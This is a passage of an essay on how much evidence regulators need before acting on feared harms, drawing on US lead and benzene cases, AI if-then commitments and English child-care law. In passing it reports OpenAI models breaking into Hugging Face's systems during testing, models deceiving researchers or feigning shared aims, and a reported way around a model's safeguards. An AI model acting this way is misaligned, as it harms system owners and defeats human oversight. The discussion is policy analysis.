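People who want to be cautious can still disagree about which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would harm animals that drink from the lake. That harm is valued at −5, and the death of the lake at −12.

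| | Iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better option, because its worst result is −12 and the worst result of adding the iron is −17. A rival rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is the gap between a result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. Under that rule, adding the iron is better, because its maximum regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

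David Resnik, a bioethicist, makes the more modest proposal that we take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. The measures should be effective and in proportion to the threat. A judge might make the father live elsewhere while the court hears evidence, and a regulator might limit a model to known customers while researchers test it. Small measures usually create small risks of their own, so this version avoids paralysis. But Resnik allows that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible, so his proposal depends almost entirely on judging what is proportionate. That is difficult without some idea of how likely the threatened harm is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

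### Lead in petrol

American courts have had to decide how much evidence an agency needs before it acts on a danger. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and other companies sued, arguing that the EPA needed proof of actual harm.

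Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. They disagreed about whether breathing it made a significant difference, given that people also took in lead from food and children ate flakes of old paint. Proof was difficult to get because the effects might take a lifetime to appear, and emissions had been at their current level for at most 20 years. Researchers also couldn't find a population that breathed no lead to use as a comparison, and they couldn't ethically poison volunteers to get results sooner.

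The EPA combined three kinds of evidence. Its scientists calculated how much lead in the air, on top of an average diet, would bring a typical man's blood to 40 micrograms per 100 grams, the level the agency treated as a warning sign. The air in parts of the larger cities already contained that much lead. Population studies found that, within a given city, people who breathed more lead had more of it in their blood, although differences in diet obscured the pattern between cities. In two laboratory experiments that accounted for diet, volunteers absorbed about as much lead as the calculations predicted. This was good evidence that lead from cars entered the blood, but it didn't show that the lead had made anyone ill.

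A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington first struck the rule down. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted factual support for a finding that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four.

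In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge Skelly Wright wrote that to endanger people is to threaten them with harm, whether or not the harm ever comes. He refused to require that the harm be probable, because danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a worse harm can be enough. The EPA could draw conclusions from incomplete data and from theory, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

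The D.C. Circuit held that the EPA was allowed to act on this evidence, but not that it had to, a limit that people who cite the decision in favour of precaution may overlook. The judges asked only whether the agency's conclusion had a rational basis, and Wright wrote that they might well have upheld a decision not to regulate lead on health grounds.

### Benzene in the workplace

Four years later the Supreme Court struck down a precautionary rule in the Benzene case, where Stevens wrote the lead opinion. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene, an industrial chemical, in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. OSHA had plenty of evidence that benzene causes leukaemia at high doses, but very little about doses at or below the existing limit.

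The main evidence was a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers, three of whom had died of leukaemia when only 0.2 deaths were expected. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one in 900 such groups. But the workers had probably handled other dangerous chemicals, and Dow's researchers found no leukaemia deaths among people who had breathed much more benzene, so they didn't regard the study as proof. An industry witness calculated that the new benzene limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

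OSHA rejected his figure without producing one of its own. Its general policy was to treat any known carcinogen as dangerous at every dose unless industry proved otherwise, and then to set the limit as low as companies could manage. It estimated that compliance would cost $266 million in investment and around $200 million in first-year running costs. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

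Stevens wrote that a workplace can be safe without being free of all risk. OSHA had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk before it could tighten that limit. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant.

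OSHA also had to show that such a risk was more likely than not to exist. An agency could meet this ordinary civil standard of proof by showing that workers probably face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, even though almost none of them will die. Stevens said OSHA needn't wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, although Justice Powell agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk before regulating.

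The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The EPA had found a "significant risk of harm", almost the same thing that Stevens required, and had gathered evidence about the exposures it wanted to reduce. OSHA had assumed that the risk existed and told industry to disprove it. Their laws also differed, with OSHA needing substantial evidence and the EPA only a rational basis. Neither court required a demonstrated injury. Stevens in effect rejected the strong precautionary principle because Congress hadn't written it into the law OSHA was applying, though he noted that Congress had done so for some other toxic substances.

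Neither case governs AI, but together they suggest what an American agency might need if Congress gave it similar powers over frontier models. The agency might be able to act before any real attack if it had experiments in which a model helped volunteers break into test systems, and a reasoned estimate of the damage. A policy that treated every large model as dangerous until its developer proved otherwise would be more like OSHA's, and Congress would probably have to authorize it explicitly. An order that gave no details of the danger, as Anthropic described the one it received in June 2026, would leave a judge very little to review.

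The significant-risk test can also leave a suspected danger in place. In 1985 the Labor Department considered the dust in cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that it had some biological effect, similar to that of the dust in cotton textile mills, which was known to damage workers' lungs. But according to a Justice Department brief, the Labor Department found too little evidence of a significant risk that a lower limit would substantially reduce. The experts had unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers, partly to protect the most susceptible and partly to learn how large the risk was.

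## The case for rules that take effect when set conditions are met

The experts who wanted medical checks for cottonseed workers didn't know how large the risk was, and the checks would have helped to show it. A government can also decide in advance what it will do if such checks reveal serious disease. It then commits to a response before there is proof of harm, but carries it out only if the disease is found, so it doesn't have to act on a prediction.

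In the case of the two-week-old girl, the council could agree with her mother that the baby will stay at home while the father lives elsewhere, and that the council will go back to court the same day if he moves back in. This postpones the question of whether he has really changed, but someone has to find out where he is sleeping, and the council has to return to court as agreed when it learns that he is back.

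### If a model can do X

People who work on AI policy call this an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model's release or pause its development until it does. A company can promise this voluntarily, or a regulator can require it.

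Karnofsky's main example is advice on chemical and biological weapons. The condition is that a model could coach a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. He suggests that a chance above 10 per cent might count as substantial. Once a model meets the condition, its developer has two duties:

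- It may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice.
- It must make terrorists very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards.

A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

Rules of this kind are attractive because people who disagree about the future can accept them. Someone who expects a model to meet the conditions next year will expect the safeguards next year too, while someone who thinks no model ever will expects developers to pay for some tests and nothing more. A company that makes such a commitment also knows what to prepare. Anthropic said its security and other safety teams had to hire quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

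If-then commitments reduce the need for forecasts but don't remove it. Researchers can investigate whether a model gives a would-be attacker good advice, but they can only predict how many people would die as a result. As Karnofsky acknowledges, strict controls on the sale of synthetic DNA might stop the attacker however good the advice was. He also thinks these commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which governments may have to notice and deal with as they appear. Teenagers' dependence on chatbots would probably be one of these gradual harms.

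### The evidence dilemma

If-then commitments are meant to solve a problem that the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, calls the "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI systems change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

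The 2025 edition warned that early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition adds that they might be harmful, giving slightly more weight to the case for waiting. Neither edition tells governments how to choose between acting early and waiting, because the report doesn't recommend policies.

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three academic leaders to help California develop an approach to AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill, but it answers the dilemma.

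Part of the answer is to accept more kinds of evidence. Besides harm that has already happened, the California report counts historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. It argues that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. This is true, but physicists could predict that because they had a well-tested theory of what happens inside the bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Adversarial tests are a better example because they at least produce observations of the model people are worried about.

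The rest of the answer is to pass laws that generate evidence. These would require companies to publish information about their models, give legal protection to outside researchers and whistleblowers, and have someone collect reports of harm after release. The California report finds clear evidence of harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, and bias, but growing and still inconclusive evidence on AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of human control. Laws that generate evidence would be most useful for risks where the evidence is inconclusive, and where some experts predict disaster within months while others looking at the same results don't expect it for decades.

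Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also the first author of the 2024 call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticized for undisclosed business ties. Bommasani and his co-authors argued that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, and they returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in 2025. On a natural reading, a ban on releasing large models would be highly committal and a duty to publish test results would not. The principle is sensible if "committal" means costly or hard to reverse, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

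In the 2024 article, Bommasani's group also called for a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with suitable responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. Quoting the group in favour of waiting can therefore be misleading, because the group wanted governments to prepare their response before the evidence arrived.

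Casper and colleagues complain that the article's proposals are too vague for anyone to know when governments have carried them out. For example, one of its four milestones is a classification of AI risks, but a detailed one already existed when the article appeared. People who demand more evidence can postpone a decision indefinitely, without ever opposing it, unless they say what evidence would satisfy them. A good if-then commitment prevents this by stating the condition in advance.

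### Rules about process and rules about substance

How much evidence a rule needs also depends on what the rule makes people do. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Substantive rules include a ban on a food ingredient or on the release of an AI model. Process rules include a requirement to print nutrition facts on food, or a duty to test an AI model, document it or report its failures.

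Officials need less evidence to justify process rules, mainly because mistaken ones do less harm. Wrongly blocking a safe model deprives the public of whatever it would have done, while wrongly requiring its developer to register it makes some employees fill in an unnecessary form. Process rules also produce information that officials need to write good substantive rules and that companies have reasons not to volunteer. Similarly, a council needs less justification to send someone to visit a baby than to take her from her family, and the visit may show that nobody needs to do more.

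Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for laws of this kind. Four of them show the range:

- **Registration.** Developers would register frontier models with the government, even models they don't intend to release.
- **Outside assessment.** An independent body would assess each model's risks and report its findings, its methods and how much access the developer gave it.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers would have to document serious incidents and report them promptly.
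- **Comparison in court.** Judges could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of similar companies.

Casper and colleagues proposed in 2025 that unreleased models be registered. A duty that began only at release would have come too late in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. Comparing companies' risk assessments in court is meant to stop them from producing worthless paperwork. A developer with a vague two-page assessment would have trouble defending it if its rivals had all run detailed tests.

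In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared these goals with the laws and institutions of Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the seven fully required outside assessment, and none provided for comparison in court. The European Union had gone furthest. The United States fully met only one goal, by having a government institute for AI safety. The survey is now out of date because California's SB 53 has introduced requirements on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

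One objection to process rules is that they lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues admit this may happen, but reply that it would be because the information had persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to want more evidence.

They are less convincing when they treat process rules as imposing almost no burden. An outside assessment takes time, and a developer that must finish one before release can't sell its model in the meantime. If the law also forbids release after a bad assessment, the duty is effectively a licensing requirement. The evidence needed to justify a process rule therefore depends partly on what happens to a company that completes the process and gets a bad result.

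### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, would use damages to combine the two approaches. Some disasters would be too large for a company to pay for or insure against, so he proposes that courts charge the company for that risk when a smaller accident happens. The company would compensate the victims and pay an extra sum, called punitive damages, to reflect the much larger disaster it had risked.

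Suppose releasing a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million, but the developer ignores most of it because it could never pay $1 trillion. Suppose also that the weakness that could cause the disaster has a one-in-ten chance of causing a small accident, after which the victims would sue and win. If the court then adds $1 billion to their compensation, the developer's expected payout rises by $100 million, which equals the expected cost of the disaster. In general, the extra award should be *PH/q*, where *P* is the probability of the disaster, *H* is the harm it would do and *q* is the probability of a small accident that ends in a successful claim.

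A small accident triggers payment, and the predicted disaster determines the amount. Nobody pays until harm has happened, and regulators don't have to work out which precautions are best.

The difficulty is that a court would have to estimate *P*, the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor have shown how unreliable such estimates are. If the true chance in the example were one in a million, the right award would be $10 million instead of $1 billion. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so imposing them on a company that had merely taken a large risk would probably require new legislation or a considerable change in the case law.

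The method also works only if small accidents tend to come before large ones. A developer whose model is safe in everyday use but could help someone start a pandemic might never face a claim. When *q* is very small, the correct award may exceed what the company owns, which brings back the problem Weil wanted to solve. Larger awards could also worsen the reluctance to investigate that Ramakrishnan describes, unless the law requires companies to investigate. Weil's proposal would therefore work better alongside process rules than in place of them.

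### Choosing the condition and measuring it

An if-then commitment depends on how well its condition is defined. Karnofsky is precise about the attacker's budget but doesn't say how much damage counts as catastrophic, and the meaning of the whole commitment depends on that. Two people could accept his example and later find that one had been thinking of a hundred deaths and the other of a million.

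Developers now mostly choose their own conditions. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these contain if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues describe large differences between them. Under Meta's framework, the company would stop development when a model reaches its "critical" level of risk. Microsoft's calls for further review and safeguards at its own "critical" level. Nvidia's requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as its own ethics committee, for models in its highest category. The frameworks typically don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, although regulators in aviation and nuclear power do.

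Companies know the most about their models, but they also have the most to lose if the condition that triggers a rule is too easy to meet. Karnofsky wants government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology to propose conditions too, so that outsiders can compare a company's choice with a stricter one.

Testing whether the condition has been met is harder still. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment, researchers would give novices a laboratory and an AI model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could substitute a harmless germ that is similarly hard to handle, but such studies are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology.

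Easy tests are conclusive only when the model fails. A model that can't answer textbook questions almost certainly can't coach a novice through making a weapon, but one that answers them all may still be a poor coach. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers can no longer show that the models are safe. This happened to several companies in 2025. Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model that May because it could no longer rule out that they were needed, though it had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

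In practice, the condition changed from the model having a given capability to the developer being unable to rule that capability out. This reverses the burden of proof, much as OSHA did when it assumed that benzene was dangerous at every dose. The reversal was easier to justify here because Anthropic accepted it voluntarily and still released the model. A government that wanted to keep models off the market on the same basis would need a much better argument. It would also need better tests, because otherwise every sufficiently capable model would meet the condition.

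Some critics think people change the condition whenever a model comes close to meeting it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a plausible commitment in 2020 would have been to pause AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and nobody has paused, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now.

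This argument depends on commitments that nobody made, and its author chose the conditions already knowing which ones models would meet. People may also have learned something since 2020. A model that deceives a researcher in a test may be less dangerous than it would have sounded then, just as GPT-2 proved less dangerous than many people feared. But a frightening ability does seem more ordinary once a popular product has it, as the essay argues. That is a good reason to write conditions down early and to make anyone who wants to relax one explain what they have learned.

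### Whether the promise holds

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

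Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new terms, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended the change in a personal capacity. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw important promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought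 the company had bound itself.

Karnofsky had described this kind of exit in 2024. He suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" that would release a company if a rival that hadn't made the same promise was close to building a more capable model. Without one, careful companies might stop, only for less careful companies to build the same dangerous model.

That is a reasonable argument for any one company, but every company can make it. If each developer will pause only when it is well ahead, none will pause in a close race, which is when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. Transformer titled its article about the revision *The end of voluntary pauses*. On this reading, the promise lasted only until keeping it might have become expensive. Karnofsky's reminder that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its mind is a defence against a charge of bad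 faith, but it doesn't protect anyone who was relying on the promise. He had himself written in 2024 that voluntary commitments shouldn't be expected to stop companies from racing towards large profits.

The new policy removed obligations, but it also contains a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular risk reports, provisions for outside review and recommendations for the whole industry. In Casper and colleagues' terms, Anthropic weakened a substantive commitment and added process commitments. If the company publishes frank reports, outsiders may learn more than they did under the old policy, but a report doesn't stop a model from being dangerous. The company can also change these commitments. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between 2 April and 8 July. Revisions can make a policy stricter, but they also mean that readers have to check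 the date of a version to know whether its promises still apply.

Other companies' promises have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found uneven compliance with earlier voluntary commitments. They also say that outsiders have so far done little to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

Legislation is the obvious way to stop a company from quietly ignoring its own if-then commitments, but it can take several forms. Transformer argued for a law that requires companies to write such commitments and keep them but doesn't dictate their content, because nobody yet knew enough to choose the right conditions. It also warned that if lawmakers waited until a model met a condition before they acted, a bill might take another two years. Under such a law, a company that expects to meet a condition next month could still rewrite its policy this month, unless the law also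 limits when and how it may do so.

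## What an English court must find before it predicts harm to a child

The threshold criteria for an English care order resemble an if-then commitment, but the people they bind can't rewrite them. Parliament wrote the criteria, and a judge decides whether a family's case meets them.

Under section 31(2) of the Children Act 1989, a court may make a care order only if the child "is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm". The harm, or the likelihood of it, must result from care that falls short of what "it would be reasonable to expect a parent to give", or from the child being beyond parental control. The same conditions apply to a supervision order, under which the child usually stays with the family while the council monitors their care. If the conditions are met, the judge must still decide what would be best for the child, and may make no order.

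### Proof about the past and a forecast from it

When a council says that a child is likely to suffer harm, the judge first decides what has already happened. The council must show that each disputed fact it relies on is more likely than not to be true. The judge then asks whether the proved facts show a "real possibility" of significant harm, even if that harm is not probable. Lord Nicholls, who settled the meaning of "likely" in 1996, described this as "a possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored", given the nature and gravity of the harm.

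A judge may act on a smaller possibility of harm when the harm would be more serious. Lady Hale, who had helped to draft the Children Act, explained this in a 2009 judgment quoted in Legal Action Group's *Fact-finding and future risk*. For example, a court may step in on a smaller chance of harm when the risk is that a child will be killed than when it is that the child will not be sent to school.

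Suppose the father of the two-week-old girl denies that he broke the older child's arm. The council has to persuade the judge that he probably did. If it succeeds, the judge treats that as a fact and may act on, say, a one-in-ten chance that the father will injure the baby too. If it fails and has no other evidence, the judge can't make a care order, however suspicious the father seems.

An official could treat an AI model in the same way. Under this approach, the Commerce Department would have had to show in June 2026 that the reported way around Fable 5's safeguards probably worked before estimating what criminals might do with it.

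### How the rule developed

The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), which lawyers call Re J, traces the rule through earlier cases. English courts name such cases by initials to hide the family's identity.

In Re H (1996), a girl said her stepfather had sexually abused her from the age of seven or eight. The council wanted to protect three younger girls in the family. The trial judge thought there was a real possibility she was telling the truth, but did not find the abuse proved, and the council had no other reason to think the younger girls were in danger. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the council by three to two.

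Lord Nicholls wrote for the majority that a judge's unresolved suspicions can't support a prediction of harm or a finding that harm has already happened. But he accepted that a court could still predict harm where a council failed to prove abuse but did prove other "profoundly worrying features" of a child's care. Lord Justice Peter Jackson quotes this passage in the Court of Appeal's *K-H (Children)* (2025). Lord Lloyd disagreed with the majority. He thought that Parliament had asked a simple question, whether there was a serious risk of harm, and that judges should answer it without too much analysis.

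The Lords considered the rule again in Re B (2008). A 16-year-old girl had accused her mother's husband of sexually abusing her and physically abusing her and her brother. The trial judge could not decide which of them was probably telling the truth, the girl or the husband. The children's guardian, who represents children's interests in court, asked the Lords to let judges predict harm from a real possibility of past abuse, but the Lords unanimously refused.

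Lady Hale reasoned that acting on suspicion alone would leave families with "no protection at all". If a judge can't rule abuse out, there is always some possibility that it happened, so the accused parent would in effect have to prove that it didn't. She also relied on the wording of the Act, which requires a council to prove any claim that a child is already suffering harm. That requirement would be pointless if the council could fail to prove an allegation and then use the same allegation to predict harm. For temporary orders, Parliament required only reasonable grounds to believe that the child is in danger, so it could have set a lower standard elsewhere if it had wanted one.

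In *In re B (Children)* (2008), the Lords also rejected the view, held by many judges since *Re H*, that a more serious allegation needs stronger proof. Lady Hale said that the standard of proof stays the same however serious the allegation or its consequences. Lord Hoffmann described a "binary system" in which a court must decide either that something happened or that it didn't. The gravity of a harm makes it easier to justify acting on a forecast, but it doesn't change what a council has to prove about the past.

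In both cases, nobody knew whether any abuse had occurred. In Re S-B (2009), someone had certainly hurt a four-week-old boy, who had bruises on his face and arms, but the trial judge could not rule out either parent. The parents separated, and the council took the mother's next baby from her at birth. The judge reasoned that the mother might have injured the first boy, so she might also injure the second. The Supreme Court, which had just replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, sent the case back for a new hearing because the possibility that she had injured the first boy was no basis for predicting harm to the second.

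The judge in Re S-B had also put the likelihood that the father was responsible at 60 per cent. The Supreme Court did not treat this later remark as a finding against him, although the figure appears to meet the civil standard, because she had wrongly demanded stronger proof. Lord Wilson returned to the problem in Re J, saying that judges who think one suspect more likely than the other to be responsible should ask whether they have in fact identified the culprit. If only one of two parents can have caused an injury, a judge who applies the right standard should fail to identify which one did only when the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

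### The mother in Re J

Re J concerned a woman whose first baby died in March 2004, aged three weeks. The baby had several broken ribs, from at least two occasions, and bruises on her face, shoulder and elbow. She also had serious untreated nappy rash. She died of asphyxia, either from a deliberate act or because her father took her into his bed after her mother had left her with him.

In 2006 a judge found that the parents had colluded to hide the truth. The judge did not identify a likely culprit, and remarked that it was debatable whether injuring the baby was worse than protecting whoever had done it. The couple later agreed to let their second child be adopted.

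The relationship ended in 2007, after the man assaulted her. The next year she began a relationship with another man, who was raising two children of his own, and in 2009 she had a daughter, who lived in the same household. Stockton-on-Tees council then learned of the earlier findings. In March 2011 it required the mother to move out, and in April it began care proceedings for all three children, who were five, four and one. She married her new partner that June, and they had a baby in December.

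The council had plenty of evidence against the mother. She had failed to protect her first baby, kept the baby away from health workers who might have noticed the injuries, and helped to deceive the court. The council chose not to rely on any of this because it wanted a clear ruling on a question that had worried social workers for years. It argued only that the mother might have been the one who injured the baby. The trial judge dismissed the case and the mother went home. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court agreed with the judge.

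Lady Hale held that a real possibility that a parent harmed one child is not enough by itself to show that the parent is likely to harm another. She thought a court would hardly ever have only that possibility to consider. It can usually ask how often the first child was injured, whether an ordinary parent would have noticed, and whether anyone delayed calling a doctor. It can also ask whether drink, drugs or violence played a part, and what has changed since.

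The Lord Chief Justice had suggested in the Court of Appeal that the council might have irresponsibly left the children at risk by holding back its evidence. Lord Wilson and Lord Hope were more forgiving, because councils needed an answer to the legal question the case raised. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the mother had looked after her new baby for more than a year with no reported cause for concern. The justices thought it would be unfair to the family to let the council start again within the same proceedings, although it could bring new ones.

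If the mother had stayed with her first partner, the result could have been different. The court would have known that someone in the home had injured a baby, and it could have predicted danger to another child there without knowing who was responsible.

### What the rule does to the odds

Some invented figures show the effect of the rule. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a mother injured her first child. A later child faces a 20 per cent risk of injury if she did and a 1 per cent risk if she didn't. The overall risk to the later child is:

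(0.5 × 20%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 10.5%

This is more than ten times the risk from a mother who is certainly innocent. But if the council has no other evidence, the court may not act on the possibility that she injured the first child.

Now suppose slightly better evidence raises the chance that she did it to 51 per cent. The overall risk rises only to about 10.7 per cent. But the judge, who previously ignored most of the risk, now treats her guilt as a fact and can put the risk at 20 per cent, nearly double the overall figure.

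A smaller risk can also count for more if it comes from a proved fact. Suppose a council proves that a father drinks heavily, and that this creates a 5 per cent risk of grave injury. A judge might well call that a real possibility, although it is less than half the risk in the mother's case.

The seven justices in Re J agreed that the possibility could not by itself justify an order, but they disagreed about whether it could count alongside proved facts. Lord Hope thought it could. He wrote that a finding that the culprit was one of two people is itself a fact, and that together with evidence about the mother's attitude or behaviour it may help to show that another child is in danger. Lady Hale and Lord Reed wrote in similar terms, and Lords Clarke and Carnwath agreed with Lord Reed.

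Lord Wilson found this illogical. He argued that if the possibility is worth nothing by itself, it can't be worth more when combined with other facts. He would let it prompt further inquiries or help to prove a disputed allegation that the mother had injured another child, but he would never let it support the prediction directly. Lord Sumption shared his misgivings, so the court divided five to two.

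Evidence that is too weak to justify an order alone may still carry some weight, which counts against Lord Wilson's reasoning. His better point was the practical one that judges would end up predicting possible future harm from past harm that was itself only possible. For example, a judge who strongly suspects a mother could cite a few missed medical appointments as the proved facts while relying almost entirely on the suspicion.

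The Court of Appeal has since used language closer to his. In K-H, Lord Justice Peter Jackson wrote that courts had repeatedly rejected basing a prediction "even in part" on unproven facts. The two judgments may be compatible, because K-H concerned disputed allegations, whereas in Re J everyone accepted that somebody had injured the baby. But a trial judge who followed Lord Hope would now have to explain that difference carefully.

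### Whether courts should ignore the possibility

The main argument against the rule is that a court must ignore a 50 per cent chance that an insurer would take into account, and a child may be harmed as a result. A case from Lancashire that reached the House of Lords in 2000 shows how uncomfortable the outcome can be. Somebody had violently shaken a seven-month-old baby at least twice, and the culprit was the mother, the father or the childminder. The court could protect the baby, who had plainly suffered harm, but not the childminder's own child, because nobody had hurt that child and the council couldn't prove that the childminder had shaken the baby. Lady Hale noted in Re J that the Court of Appeal had reached its conclusion about the childminder's child without enthusiasm.

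Judges also treat the possibility inconsistently. Once the threshold has been met, a court choosing an order may take into account that a parent could be the culprit, even though it can't use that possibility to find the threshold met. Lord Nicholls said in a 2003 case that it would be "grotesque" to proceed at that later stage as if the child were at risk from neither parent. Lord Reed saw the attraction of Lord Lloyd's simpler question but thought it was too late to reconsider Re H.

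Supporters of the rule can reply that the figures in the example are falsely precise. Judges rarely have a reliable number for the future risk, let alone for the chance that a parent did something years ago. If they could combine one guess with another, almost any accusation might be enough to take a child away, because few parents can prove that they never did something in their own homes. Lord Hope recalled a case in Ayrshire, where officials took eight children from three families on inadequate evidence. Overturning the orders took several years, and reuniting the families took many more months of skilled work.

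The rule also applies only to long-term orders. Lady Hale pointed out that reasonable suspicion is enough for a council to investigate, and even for temporary protection. A temporary order gives the court time to find out what happened, and if it can't, the parents get the benefit of the doubt. That division seems fair when the alternative is to place a child permanently with another family.

But it is fair only if courts are willing to find out what happened. In the Court of Appeal case *G (A Child)* (2025), the mother was 16 when her first baby died in 2018, aged five months. Medical experts broadly agreed that he had brain, eye and spinal cord injuries of the kind that shaking or an impact can cause. The coroner reached an open verdict and prosecutors took no action. The mother denied handling him roughly. After she had a second baby in January 2025, the council asked the family court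 to decide whether she had caused the first baby's death.

The trial judge refused to investigate the death. An inquiry would have taken close to a year, cost a great deal and put more stress on the mother, which could have harmed the new baby. He assumed the council could prove she had caused the death in a moment's loss of control, and concluded that even then the plans for the new baby would be much the same. If she still acted impulsively, the council could prove that from her recent behaviour. The baby had lived with her under supervision since birth, and the council had no current plan to separate them.

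The Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's decision by two to one in July 2025. Graeme Bentley, in Local Government Lawyer, thought the split showed continuing uncertainty about when courts will investigate old allegations. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal, according to *G (A Child)* by 1GC Family Law, whose barristers represented the guardian. The trial judge had good reasons, but his decision means that if the council later wants to remove the baby, it can't rely on the first baby's death as evidence that the mother is dangerous unless a court decides how that baby died.

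### When the feared harm is emotional

Parents who lose the argument about the threshold can still argue that the proposed order goes too far. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects family life, so an order must be necessary and proportionate to the danger. The test is strictest for adoption, where a court may cut the tie between parent and child only when, in Lady Hale's words, "nothing else will do".

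She wrote that in a second case called Re B, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. It concerned a small girl nobody had harmed. Harding's *Out of harm's way* recounts that the girl had been in foster care since birth. Her parents took up every visit the council offered, made the visits enjoyable and built a very good relationship with her. The trial judge nevertheless made a care order with a plan for adoption.

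He had serious concerns about both parents. The mother's stepfather had abused her from the age of 15, and when she finally left him, she left their child behind. She had convictions for fraud and perverting the course of justice, and the judge found that she lied compulsively. A psychiatrist diagnosed her with a disorder in which distress appears as physical symptoms, and a moderate form of another in which people feign illness. He feared she would involve her daughter in this, perhaps through unnecessary medical treatment. The father had a long criminal record and a history of drug use.

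The experts disagreed. One assessment was negative because the parents would not cooperate, while the guardian supported letting the girl live at home under a court order. The judge thought any plan to keep her safe at home would require the parents to work with social workers, whom they had fought for years. The Supreme Court let his decision stand, with Lady Hale dissenting. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Rix had called the case "a powerful but also troubling example of the state exercising precautionary responsibilities". He was troubled that the danger lay less in physical abuse than in "moral and emotional risk", which is more subjective.

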